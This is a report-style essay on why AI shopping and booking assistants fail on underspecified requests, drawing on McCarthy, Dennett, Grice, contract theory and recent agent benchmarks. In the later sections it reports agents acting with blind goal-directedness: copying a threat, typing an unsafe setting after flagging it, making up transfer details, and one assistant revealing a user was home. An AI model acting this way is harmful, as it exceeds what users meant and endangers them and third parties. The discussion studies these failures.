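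Kireyev also estimated how much each model would pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale, for a room at around $250. The estimates ran from $68 to $1,071. Even within one family they varied widely, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $500 for its smallest version, Nano. He warns that the dollar amounts depend on how the options are presented, but the order of the models was stable. The models that paid attention to the options at all generally valued quality more than human guests do in earlier research. (Five models mostly just picked whichever hotel came first.)

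So an assistant left to its own judgement may make the opposite mistake and buy comfort the user didn't want. Kireyev's models had preferences, but these weren't tied to any particular guest. A company that switched its assistant to a smaller model to save money could change what its customers pay for hotels without the company or the customers realising.

The models' extra criteria are also rather narrow. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 shopping trials in which 17 models relied heavily on customer ratings. When the researchers made the ratings equal, the models chose almost entirely on price. Price and ratings together are a better proxy objective than price alone, but still a proxy. An airline's rating reflects what other passengers thought of it, so it doesn't help the assistant work out whether this passenger has a suitcase.

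The user's wording also affects what the assistant chooses. In an experiment with offers from Amazon sellers, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance. When the researchers told it to prioritise price, this rose to 70%. By asking for the cheapest flight, the speaker probably made her assistant less likely to consider anything else. Even then, the model in the experiment passed over the cheapest offer in 30% of cases. Some of those choices may have been sensible and others mistakes, but the percentages don't show which.

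Better models do infer some needs. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on planning trips in an invented world of flights, hotels and attractions. Many of the requests mentioned a type of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "with children", and the assistant had to work out which facilities those travellers would need. The strongest model, GPT-5.6, met all of these needs in 46.3% of the tasks that had them and failed in 53.7%. Its next most common failure, planning journeys that were impossible in the time available, affected only 13.3%.

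The test is strict, because an assistant fails if it misses even one kind of facility in one city. The researchers also decided what each type of traveller requires, and not every real family would agree. But the assistants had the information they needed to pass, since the request named the type of traveller and the search tools listed the facilities. The speaker's assistant had less information, because "cheapest flight" doesn't suggest a suitcase.

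The results for ordinary shopping are similar. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy when a request left at most one requirement implicit, and 27.2% when it left three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect. Nearly all the models read the shopper's profile, so they mostly had the information but failed to use it.

### What is left of the argument

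An assistant tends to minimize a feature the buyer didn't mention when the seller can charge separately for it, few buyers check it, and the assistant has no particular reason to think of it. Baggage allowances, arrival times and refund terms can easily meet all three conditions. The loss on a single ticket is still limited, and the assistant won't always minimize every unmentioned feature, because some features come bundled, the law requires others, and the model may guess that the buyer wants them.

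An assistant can also see much of this before paying. The speaker's assistant couldn't have known that the organisers might move her talk, and she may not have known either. But it could have compared fare A with fare B and found that the extra 60 euros paid for a suitcase, an earlier arrival and free changes. It could then have checked these three things against her calendar or mentioned them to her, without imagining everything that could go wrong on a trip.

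## Why can't the user state everything that matters?

The traveller who ended up with fare A would have got fare B if her request had mentioned her suitcase, the last train and the talk that might move. But better requests are not a complete solution, because users can't state everything that matters.

Better requests help, but no request can include everything that matters, for four reasons. The possible exceptions are endless. Most of them aren't worth the time it takes to write them down. People leave out whatever they expect a sensible listener to fill in. And buyers often don't yet know what they want.

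### The exceptions never run out

In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy described the "qualification problem". He wanted to express common sense in logic, but found that fully stating when an action will succeed takes an impractical number of conditions. In his example, crossing a river in a rowing boat requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and however long the list gets, somebody can still think of another requirement.

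"Book the cheapest flight" has the same problem. The cheapest flight is the right one only if it lands in time for the last train, uses the airport near the talk rather than the one 90 kilometres away, leaves enough time to change planes, avoids any country she needs a visa to pass through, and gets her to the hotel while somebody is still at the desk. Even if she spent an afternoon on this list, she could still leave out something that matters, such as a strike by baggage handlers.

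McCarthy uses an old puzzle to show how tiresome the alternative is. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagines a man who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. If the puzzle rules out bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

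McCarthy proposed replacing the list with a default rule that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then assumes that the only obstacles are the ones that follow from the facts it has. If no fact implies a leak, it assumes the boat doesn't leak. McCarthy called this step circumscription. Circumscription breaks a rule of ordinary logic, in which a conclusion that follows from a set of facts also follows from any larger set that contains them. Adding the fact that the boat has a leak removes the conclusion that it can be used to cross the river.

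If the default is to book the cheapest flight, the traveller only has to mention what would make that flight the wrong one. People rely on such defaults all day, so an endless list of possible exceptions doesn't make delegation hopeless. Some exceptions also matter much more than others. Luggage, arrival times, refunds, dates and companions probably account for most of the trouble with flights, and an assistant's designers could write that short list themselves.

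However, the conclusion is only as good as the facts behind it. In a puzzle, everyone accepts that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text mentions or implies. In life, McCarthy says, the same assumption gives only a conjecture, and a cautious program might look for more facts before carrying out its plan. An assistant that sees no objection to fare A in the request and pays at once is assuming, as it could in a puzzle, that the request covers everything relevant to her trip.

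Probabilities don't easily solve this problem either. McCarthy points out that people usually don't think of a sea monster, so they don't judge it to be unlikely. Somebody had to think that the organisers might move the talk before the 20% chance of that could enter the calculation.

### Most exceptions aren't worth writing down

Even if the user could think of every exception, she would be unwise to write them all out. Economists have studied this problem in contracts, which would ideally specify what each side must do in every possible situation but in practice leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that instructions to machines have gaps for much the same reasons.

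They give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody thought of the situation. Others arise because thinking and drafting would take more effort than they are worth, or because a court couldn't check whether a condition had been met. People also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more later and renegotiate, or prefer to let a court with better information fill the gap if a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write about the goals that designers give to machines, but the same reasons apply to a shopper's request.

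Suppose, for illustration, that the traveller needs 20 seconds to think of an exception and type it, and values her time at 18 euros an hour. Each exception then costs her 10 cents' worth of time. If it protects her against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 60 euros, it is worth only 6 cents, so she is right to leave it out.

If there are 200 independent exceptions like that, writing them out would take her more than an hour and cost 20 euros, to avoid an expected loss of 12 euros. She is right to leave them all out, but something will go wrong on about 18% of her trips.

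Writing a fact down is worth more to her if she can reuse the sentence. "I always travel with a suitcase" costs her 10 cents to write once and, on the same assumptions, is worth 1.20 euros over twenty trips. So the cost of writing things down explains why users leave out one-off facts, such as a talk that might move, much better than it explains why they leave out permanent ones.

The economics also suggests that users should be careful with the word "cheapest". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a well-known result about jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though the scores are easy to measure. Price is similarly easy to measure when booking a flight, and an assistant told to minimize it may neglect the user's other preferences. A user who can't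 list them all might do better to ask for "a reasonably cheap flight", which lets the assistant pay a little more for an earlier arrival.

When the agent is a person, law and custom fill many of the gaps in their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. A vase appears in her path, and her contract doesn't mention vases. She walks around it anyway, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore it.

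She does so because her contract includes implied terms as well as written ones. Her employer might charge her for the vase or fire her. Other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty. Her employer knows she can work this out, so he doesn't need to think of vases when he hires her. She can also count on the implied terms being reasonable, so she isn't obliged to finish the job if he locks her out.

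A fixed rule against breaking vases wouldn't achieve the same thing. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, though the patients may care a great deal if they consider it sacred. So Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation, rather than machines programmed with its norms one by one.

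Knowing a community's norms helps with only some of the gaps in a shopping request. It should stop an assistant from removing a stranger from the queue for a gym class. But no community condemns people for booking a cheap flight that lands after the last train, and plenty of sensible people book one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms as a separate research problem from learning one person's preferences.

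### People leave out what they expect a listener to fill in

Requests are also short because of the way people normally talk. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, and he set out rules, or maxims, that they expect each other to follow. His two maxims of quantity are to say as much as the conversation requires and to say no more than that.

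Davies (2000) gives an everyday example. One person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't literally answer the question, but the listener assumes it is relevant, as it would be if the milk had run out and the speaker was about to buy some. Grice called a meaning that listeners work out this way an implicature.

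Users bring the same habits to an assistant. A traveller would sound odd if she wrote that she wanted to arrive safely, in the right country and with her luggage, so she writes "cheapest flight" and trusts the assistant to assume the rest. The rule against saying too much is the weaker of the two. *logic and conversation* (2020), a set of reading notes on Grice's work, reports that he called it "disputable". Users also don't need to worry about boring a machine, but people don't easily drop a habit that works with everyone else they talk to.

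The habit also applies when people give permission to spend money. In a 2023 opinion quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might fit the parent's words but very probably not a reasonable understanding of them. In this report's terms, the babysitter followed a standing instruction and committed overreach.

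According to the news outlet KRDO, Barrett added that the answer could depend on other facts, including less obvious ones. For instance, the babysitter would look much more sensible if the family had already planned a trip to the park, but someone who heard only the parent's sentence couldn't know about that plan.

People may also disagree about what goes without saying. The parent and the babysitter may both think the limits are obvious but have different limits in mind. Barrett was defending a legal doctrine about how courts should read laws that delegate power. Some scholars object that, in empirical research, ordinary readers give a decision's importance less weight than the doctrine requires. Squitieri, in *Placing Legal Context in Context*, replies that these critics confuse factual context with legal context. Their dispute is about statutes, but it should also concern anyone who gives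 an AI assistant a credit card and one vague sentence of instruction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives an extreme hypothetical example of this. A man in a wheelchair has an elderly mother who is trapped in a burning building. He owns an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes whatever he specifies happen. It doesn't understand English, so he specifies that his mother end up far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

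The man doesn't think to forbid either plan because a human rescuer wouldn't consider them. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whoever grants it shares all the wisher's criteria for judging outcomes. In that case, the wisher could just ask the granter to do whatever he should wish for, or say nothing.

The argument is persuasive for a device that searches every physically possible outcome, but a booking assistant only chooses from a short list. Yudkowsky allows for this by putting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" in a separate class.

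Sharing the user's values also isn't enough for purchases. The Outcome Pump needs no information about the world, because it makes the outcome happen, but an assistant has to choose before it knows how things will turn out. The traveller's husband may want exactly what she wants for her trip, but he will still book the wrong flight if she hasn't told him the talk might move.

### Buyers often don't know what they want yet

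Users also often can't state a preference because they haven't formed it yet. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can give a size, a price and a colour. She may not know that boots come in narrow and wide fittings, or that the depth of the tread affects which ground she can safely walk on, so she can't say which fitting or tread she wants. Asking her won't help much until she understands how the options differ.

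The boots come from Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, who object that designers of assistants and tests usually treat every user as an expert with a complete set of preferences. In their alternative model, CoPref, a user starts with opinions on only a few of a product's features and forms more during the conversation. How she forms them depends on the feature:

- For a *search* feature, such as price, she already knows what she wants, and a question is enough.
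- For an *experience* feature, she has to see examples before she knows what she likes.
- For a *credence* feature, such as the choice between two fabrics called viscose and lyocell, she needs an explanation first.

Saracay and colleagues built a test called CoShop based on this model, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each simulated user is based on a real person, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searches a catalogue of about 27,000 to 39,000 items and recommends five. The simulated user picks one, considering only the features she has formed a preference about by then.

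The score is "team accuracy", the share of cases in which the user picks the target. A team can fail because the target isn't among the five, or because it is there and the user doesn't recognise it. With GPT-5.2, for example, the target clothing item was among the five 65% of the time, but users picked it only 56% of the time. That 56% was also the highest score any model reached:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
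|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to find them out through conversation, so poor searching doesn't explain most of the errors. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when it could learn any preference by asking a question, and 27.7% when some features needed an example or an explanation.

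The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they rarely explained anything. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said clearly, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model that typically used all five turns, had the best average, 36%. Its average rose to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of items during the conversation with complete ones, but fell to 24% when they gave it the user's history instead.

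These scores probably make the problem look worse than it is. The researchers sorted features by comparing how often a person chose them with how common they were in the catalogue, and some of the results are hard to believe. The author's name requires an explanation for all 100 simulated readers, and all 100 clothes shoppers have to see an example to judge whether they want something waterproof, although most real people can say whether they want a waterproof coat. The software that matched the assistants' questions to features was also only 74% accurate. An assistant that missed the target could still have made a good purchase, because the shopper might have liked another sweater just as much.

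In other ways the test is easier than real shopping. A simulated user always forms a preference after one suitable example or explanation, and that preference never changes.

Better evidence that people lack ready-made preferences comes from a small study of 25 real people, who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. After seeing examples, they stated a preference 85% of the time, and after an explanation, 75% of the time.

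The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so their count may include answers that participants typed just to move on. A study of 25 people and one garment also can't show how common the problem is in general. But sweaters are familiar, and 28% of participants said they knew them very well. People are unlikely to have more complete preferences about hiking boots or travel insurance.

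### Can common sense fill the gaps?

The best reply to these arguments is that language models have already absorbed common sense. McCarthy had to write down that boats need oars, whereas a modern model has learned such things from a vast amount of text about boats, flights and travel. It doesn't need to be told that someone who wants their mother out of a burning building wants her out alive. Yudkowsky wouldn't dispute this. In a note he added to his essay in 2024, he wrote that it was about how complicated human values are, not whether AI could understand them. That complexity matters for what goals an AI would need to have.

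The reply answers the sea monster example and most of the vase examples. It also answers much of the argument from Grice, because a model trained on millions of conversations can often infer what a speaker left unsaid. The travel-planning test TREK showed that assistants don't always use what they have learned, but better models may well make that mistake less often.

However, an assistant needs both general common sense and knowledge of the particular situation to decide what to do. McCarthy's paper begins by separating these two kinds of knowledge.

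Suppose a user is away at a conference and asks for the cheapest flight home at the end of the week. The cheapest one leaves at noon on Friday. A model can have the general knowledge that people dislike 1 a.m. arrivals and long layovers, and that parents want to be with a child who is having an operation. But this user's child has surgery on Friday morning, and the model can't learn that situational fact from any amount of text about other families.

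A user could also easily leave out the surgery. She has thought about little else all week, and everyone close to her knows about it. A colleague who had worked beside her would never suggest the noon flight, so she may forget that the assistant doesn't know. The assistant can reason well and still assume there is no operation, because none of the facts it has imply one. One more sentence from her would change its choice. The assistant may find the surgery in a calendar it can read, but then it is looking up a situational fact rather than using common sense.

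An assistant can guess some facts about a user's situation. If nine out of ten people on trips like the speaker's carried a suitcase, an assistant that assumed one would usually be right. But very few travellers have a child in surgery on any given Friday, and it would be absurd for an assistant to plan around one for every customer. Guessing therefore works worst for unusual facts, which include some of the most important ones.

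Missing information causes failures in some kinds of work. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied why assistants fail. In one part of the study, GPT-4o attempted 115 retail customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing an address, and failed 39. In a third of those failures, the main cause was that the assistant lacked complete information at the point of failure. The share was 19% for a system that diagnosed faults in cloud services, and zero in two other collections of mostly web, file, software and maths tasks.

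GPT-4o is an old model, and a third here means only 13 of 39 cases. The category also doesn't separate facts the customer could have supplied from facts nobody had. Still, it makes sense that the share was highest in the tasks that depended most on what a particular customer wanted.

Common sense can also suggest which situational facts to look for. A model that has learned how families live can infer that a parent might have a fixed appointment on a Friday, even if it knows nothing about this particular parent. It could then ask whether she needs to be home by a certain time.

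## Why can't the assistant foresee every consequence?

If the assistant asked the mother at the conference when she has to be home, it would learn about her child's operation, but not about a strike, a burst pipe at the airport, or her sister's decision on Thursday to travel with her. An assistant that tried to ask about every possibility would never finish asking, so it would never book the flight.

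The argument that no assistant can foresee every consequence goes like this:

1. The effects of a purchase depend partly on facts that the assistant has no record of.
2. Working out which of the recorded facts matter takes time, and the assistant has only so much of it.
3. Some effects depend on what other people do later, and those people may not have decided yet.
4. So no check that the assistant can finish will cover every effect.

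Suppose a man asks his assistant to order a sofa. The assistant has his address, his budget and the size of his living room. It doesn't have the width of the bend in his stairs, because nobody has measured it. His employer may also call him in to work on delivery day, but even the employer doesn't know that yet.

The assistant doesn't have time to check every consequence because facts often matter only in combination. A suitcase, for example, is a problem only if the fare excludes luggage. If the assistant has 1,000 facts about the user and the product, they form 499,500 pairs. At a thousandth of a second per check, checking every pair would take about eight minutes, and checking every group of three would take 46 hours.

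A faster computer would shorten the search, and a sensible program would skip most of the combinations, so time is the weakest part of the argument. But no computer can look up the width of a staircase that nobody has measured, or a decision that nobody has made. An assistant therefore can't foresee every consequence, and neither can a human travel agent.

### The frame problem

Picking out the facts that matter turned out to be hard even for programs that had very few of them.

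In 1969, John McCarthy, who later described the qualification problem, and Patrick Hayes were trying to express actions in formal logic, so that a program could prove in advance that its plan would work. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. The proof failed, because nothing in the logic established that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a line for that, which in simplified form is:

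has(telephone, *s*) → has(telephone, result(look up, *s*))

Here *s* is the situation before the action, and result(look up, *s*) is the situation after it. The formula means that anyone who has a telephone before looking up a number still has one afterwards. They needed another formula to establish that the person being called was still at home.

For each action, a program may need a separate line stating each condition that the action doesn't change. With 50 actions and 1,000 conditions, that could require as many as 50,000 lines. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

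Assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions works for updating a phone book, but it fails when one change causes another.

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot called R1 that learns its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has in its memory the fact that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it doesn't work out that the bomb will come along with the battery.

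An assistant can make R1's mistake with airlines' rules too. Many airlines cancel the return flight of a passenger who doesn't turn up for the outbound one. An assistant that books a cheaper outbound flight and leaves the original one unused can therefore lose the passenger the return flight, even if it had been given the airline's terms.

R1's designers next build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. Their last robot, R2D1, can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant effects to ignore.

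More information wouldn't save these robots. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the correct probability of everything that might follow from its plan, including a 99.7% chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find that number among all the useless ones in time. So Dennett sees the frame problem as the question of how anyone uses the right knowledge at the right moment and ignores the rest, which is much broader than the problem of having too many logical statements.

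Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, similarly defines the problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, whom Wheeler discusses, blamed the problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behaviour relies on internal representations of the world.

Language models don't settle that dispute, but they have changed the practical problem. Given a request for a cheap flight, they readily bring up baggage fees without working through irrelevant proofs like the ones about the colour of the walls. An assistant built on such a model is unlikely to get stuck outside the room like R2D1. It is much more likely to act and miss an important consequence, like the robot that pulled out the wagon with the bomb still on it.

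### People miss consequences too

The sociologist Robert Merton listed five causes of unforeseen results in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He was writing about society, but all five also occur in shopping:

- Ignorance: the buyer lacks a fact, perhaps because finding it would take more time than it seems to be worth.
- Error: the buyer misjudges the situation, often by repeating what worked before. The hotel that was quiet in March is next to a music festival in July.
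- The "imperious immediacy of interest": the buyer wants the immediate result so much that later effects drop out of consideration. The coat is 60% off, and nobody reads the words "final sale".
- Basic values: the buyer acts on principle without considering what follows. Somebody who never flies books a train that arrives after the wedding.
- Predictions that change what they predict: a hundred thousand assistants recommend the same quiet beach.

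More information removes ignorance and prevents some errors, but it helps much less with the other three causes. Even with complete records, an assistant that pursues the lowest price has something like Merton's immediacy problem. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen consequences aren't always bad. For example, the speaker might have sat next to a future client on her late flight.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was more worried about speed. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, when it is too late for criticism to help. Being able to stop the machine doesn't help an owner who doesn't know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work but give no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient can't stand up. Similarly, Matt Robb could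 have switched Muse off at 9:27 on the evening of the keyboard sale, but he didn't know that it was telling a stranger he was at home.

Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His example is a bottle factory run for maximum output. It can make so many unsellable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. An assistant told to "keep me stocked" could similarly overfill a kitchen cupboard, though with less serious results.

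Nobody could have predicted which month the bottles would stop selling. But anyone who has run a factory knows that unsold stock is a risk, and an inventory limit would have saved the owner even without a forecast.

### Six ways a purchase goes wrong

Users don't need an assistant that foresees everything. They need one that foresees the consequences that matter to them, and for purchases most of these probably fall into six classes:

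| Class | What the assistant can check | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes in time | Calendar, last trains, opening hours, delivery dates | A buyer comes for a keyboard while the seller is unavailable |
| Total cost | Luggage, taxes, fees, travel from the airport | The cheap fare costs more than the expensive one |
| Cancellation terms | Refunds, changes, returns and their deadlines | The organisers move the talk and the ticket is worthless |
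| Companions | Who else is coming, and what they need | A man with a stick faces three flights of stairs |
| Eligibility | Age limits, visas, licences, residence | A 22-year-old can't collect a car that the firm rents only to over-25s |
| Effects on others | Who loses a place, waits or has to travel | A stranger loses her spot in a gym class |

These classes spare the assistant from having to list every exception, because a check doesn't depend on the cause of the problem. "Do you have to be home by a certain time?" covers a child's operation, a wedding, a night shift and a dog that needs letting out, without the assistant having to think of any of them. A refundable ticket likewise protects the traveller against a strike, an illness, a rescheduled talk and causes that neither she nor the assistant has imagined.

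Failures in these classes are also predictable in bulk, in the way that an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. Suppose each class has a 2% chance of causing trouble on any one booking, independently of the others. The chance that a booking has at least one problem is then:

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

Any single booking will most likely be fine, and nobody can tell in advance which ones won't be. But a company that makes 1,000 such bookings can expect about 114 with a problem, usually between 94 and 134. A user who makes 20 bookings has a 91% chance of at least one problem. The 2% figure is invented, and real problems cluster (a companion can bring both extra costs and a schedule conflict). But a company with millions of users could estimate the true rates from its own complaints and refunds, and then it couldn't reasonably call the next missed train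 unforeseeable.

Dennett gives a reason to be cautious about lists like this one. Two AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, wanted to give programs a stock of stereotyped situations, each with its normal features and usual surprises. Dennett thought this worked well as long as events fit the stereotypes. When they didn't, the program behaved as rigidly as an insect until a designer added a patch, and each patch relied on the future resembling the past.

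The six classes have gaps. None of them covers a printer cartridge that doesn't fit the printer, so a designer would have to add a class for compatibility, and no doubt others later. For shopping, relying on such a list still seems sensible, because next year's hotel bookings will go wrong in much the same ways as this year's, and a company can add a class once complaints arrive. Dennett also suspects that clever people avoid disasters less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. A list of classes is one way to give an assistant a record of such mistakes.

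A class only helps the assistant know where to look, however, and it still has to find the fact or ask for it.

### Do assistants look ahead?

In *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), Chae, Kim and colleagues begin with the example of an assistant that repeatedly buys a non-refundable plane ticket. They argue that people avoid this mistake because they have a "world model", a sense of what an action will lead to.

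One study used 100 tasks on realistic test websites to check whether language models could predict the result of an action. Each model was given a page, the correct action and two candidates for the next page, one real and one similar but wrong. Four leading models of the time picked the real page 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. People did far better. The wrong pages were deliberately hard to tell from the real ones, so the test may have understated the models' ability.

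The models did much better when they didn't have to predict what their actions would do. GPT-4o picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw where each action would lead. So part of its difficulty was foreseeing outcomes rather than judging them.

Chae and colleagues then trained a small model to predict what each action would change on the page. The assistant proposed several actions, the small model described their effects, and another model scored the predicted results. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 12.8% to 16.6%. With a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, the gain was large on map tasks, from 11.6% to 22.3%, but tiny on shopping tasks, from 18.8% to 19.3%. The researchers suspect that shopping search results vary too much for the small model to learn.

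Predictions from a model that hadn't been trained to make them didn't help. On a sample of 200 tasks, the assistant succeeded 18.0% of the time without predictions, 17.5% with predictions from GPT-4o-mini, and 22.0% with predictions from the trained model. In a sample of 50 of the trained model's wrong predictions, 42% included something that wouldn't have been there, such as products the shop didn't sell.

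These models are long out of date, but the method has a more lasting limit, which is that it predicts only one page ahead. Even a perfect version would have predicted only that clicking "buy" on the speaker's flight leads to a confirmation page, which wouldn't have helped with the last train.

Recent results give little reason to expect much from adding a predictor. According to *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), it hardly helps assistants that already have tutorials for the task. That may be because tutorials already include lessons from other people's mistakes. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

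Other research examines whether assistants consider consequences at all. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) use the term "blind goal-directedness" in *Just Do It!?* for a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is safe, possible or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for assistants that control a desktop computer, 30 of each of three types, and tested nine models on them. Another model judged whether each assistant had set out to take the undesirable action and whether it had completed it.

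| Type of task | Example | Set out to do it | Finished it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, harmful context | Post the contents of a file, which turn out to be a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous request | Run the script that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the wrong one deletes the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible request | Protect confidential files by giving everyone access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

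Across all the tasks, the assistants set out to do the wrong thing in 80.8% of cases and finished it in 41.3%. The best model, Claude Opus 4, set out to do it in 63.3% of tasks, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5 and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, seldom did damage, but only because it was bad at using a computer. It set out to do the wrong thing in 88.8% of tasks and finished it in 17.7%.

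The 80.8% is not an error rate for ordinary use. The researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably brought out the behaviour, and few ordinary requests contain a hidden threat or a contradiction. They compared the judge's verdicts with people's on only 48 runs, all from one model. The verdicts matched 93.75% of the time, and the judge slightly overcounted bad intentions. All nine models are also more than a year old.

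How the assistants failed is more informative. Shayegani and colleagues describe three patterns:

- Some assistants thought only about how to take the next step. With a violent threat open on the screen, GPT-4.1 worked out where to click to copy it.
- Some identified the danger and went ahead. One noted that a setting would let anyone read and change the files, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the unsafe one.
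- Some treated the request as sufficient reason. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition was unsafe and unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, and then tried to create it because the user had asked.

The frame problem doesn't excuse these errors. The second script was in the same folder as the first, and reading both would have taken seconds. When requests were ambiguous, some assistants made up email addresses and transfer amounts when they could have asked. In each case the assistant skipped a quick check, as does an assistant that buys the first flight on the list.

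Some models did much better when the researchers told them to pause before each step and reflect on the context. Claude Opus 4's rate of bad intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less, and one small model got slightly worse. So Claude Opus 4 could often recognise the problem but didn't look for it unless told to, and even then it went wrong on about one task in five.

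Researchers have since found similar weaknesses with other harmless-looking requests. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests models including Claude 4.5 Opus on 300 such requests, and *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sets out to elicit unsafe behaviour from assistants without malicious instructions. People can also find such tasks hard to judge. Two annotators who reviewed the 300 tasks initially agreed on 93.67% of them and had to discuss the remaining 19 or so.

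### Being careful without foresight

An assistant can also protect its user against consequences it hasn't foreseen by preferring actions that leave other options open. AI researchers have turned this idea into side-effect penalties, which lower an action's score according to how much else it changes.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measure the change by its effect on what the machine could still achieve. Besides its main task, the machine gets a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. For each possible action, it estimates how well it could still do on those goals afterwards, and compares this with doing nothing:

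score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ / *N*) × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the machine could do on auxiliary goal *i* after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Σ adds up the differences over all the auxiliary goals. *N* is the total the machine could achieve on those goals by doing nothing, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units. The designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the machine is.

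Suppose a traveller has 1,000 euros, and a trip is worth 300 euros to her. She can buy a non-refundable ticket for 140 euros, or a refundable one for 200 euros, with a 20-euro cancellation charge. The reward is the value of the trip minus the price, so the non-refundable ticket gives a reward of 160 and the refundable one 100. To keep the calculation short, the example includes only one auxiliary goal, having money for something else.

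If the assistant buys nothing, she has 1,000 euros for other things. After the non-refundable ticket, she has 860, a change of 140. After the refundable ticket, she could cancel and have 980, a change of 20. The scores are therefore 160 − 0.14λ and 100 − 0.02λ:

| λ | Non-refundable | Refundable | Nothing | The assistant buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 100 | 0 | The non-refundable ticket |
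| 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 0 | The refundable ticket |
| 6,000 | −680 | −20 | 0 | Nothing |

The refundable ticket scores higher than the other one when λ passes 500. The assistant never has to imagine why she might cancel. Turner and colleagues found that the method produced careful behaviour in small grid worlds even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals didn't have to resemble what the designer cared about.

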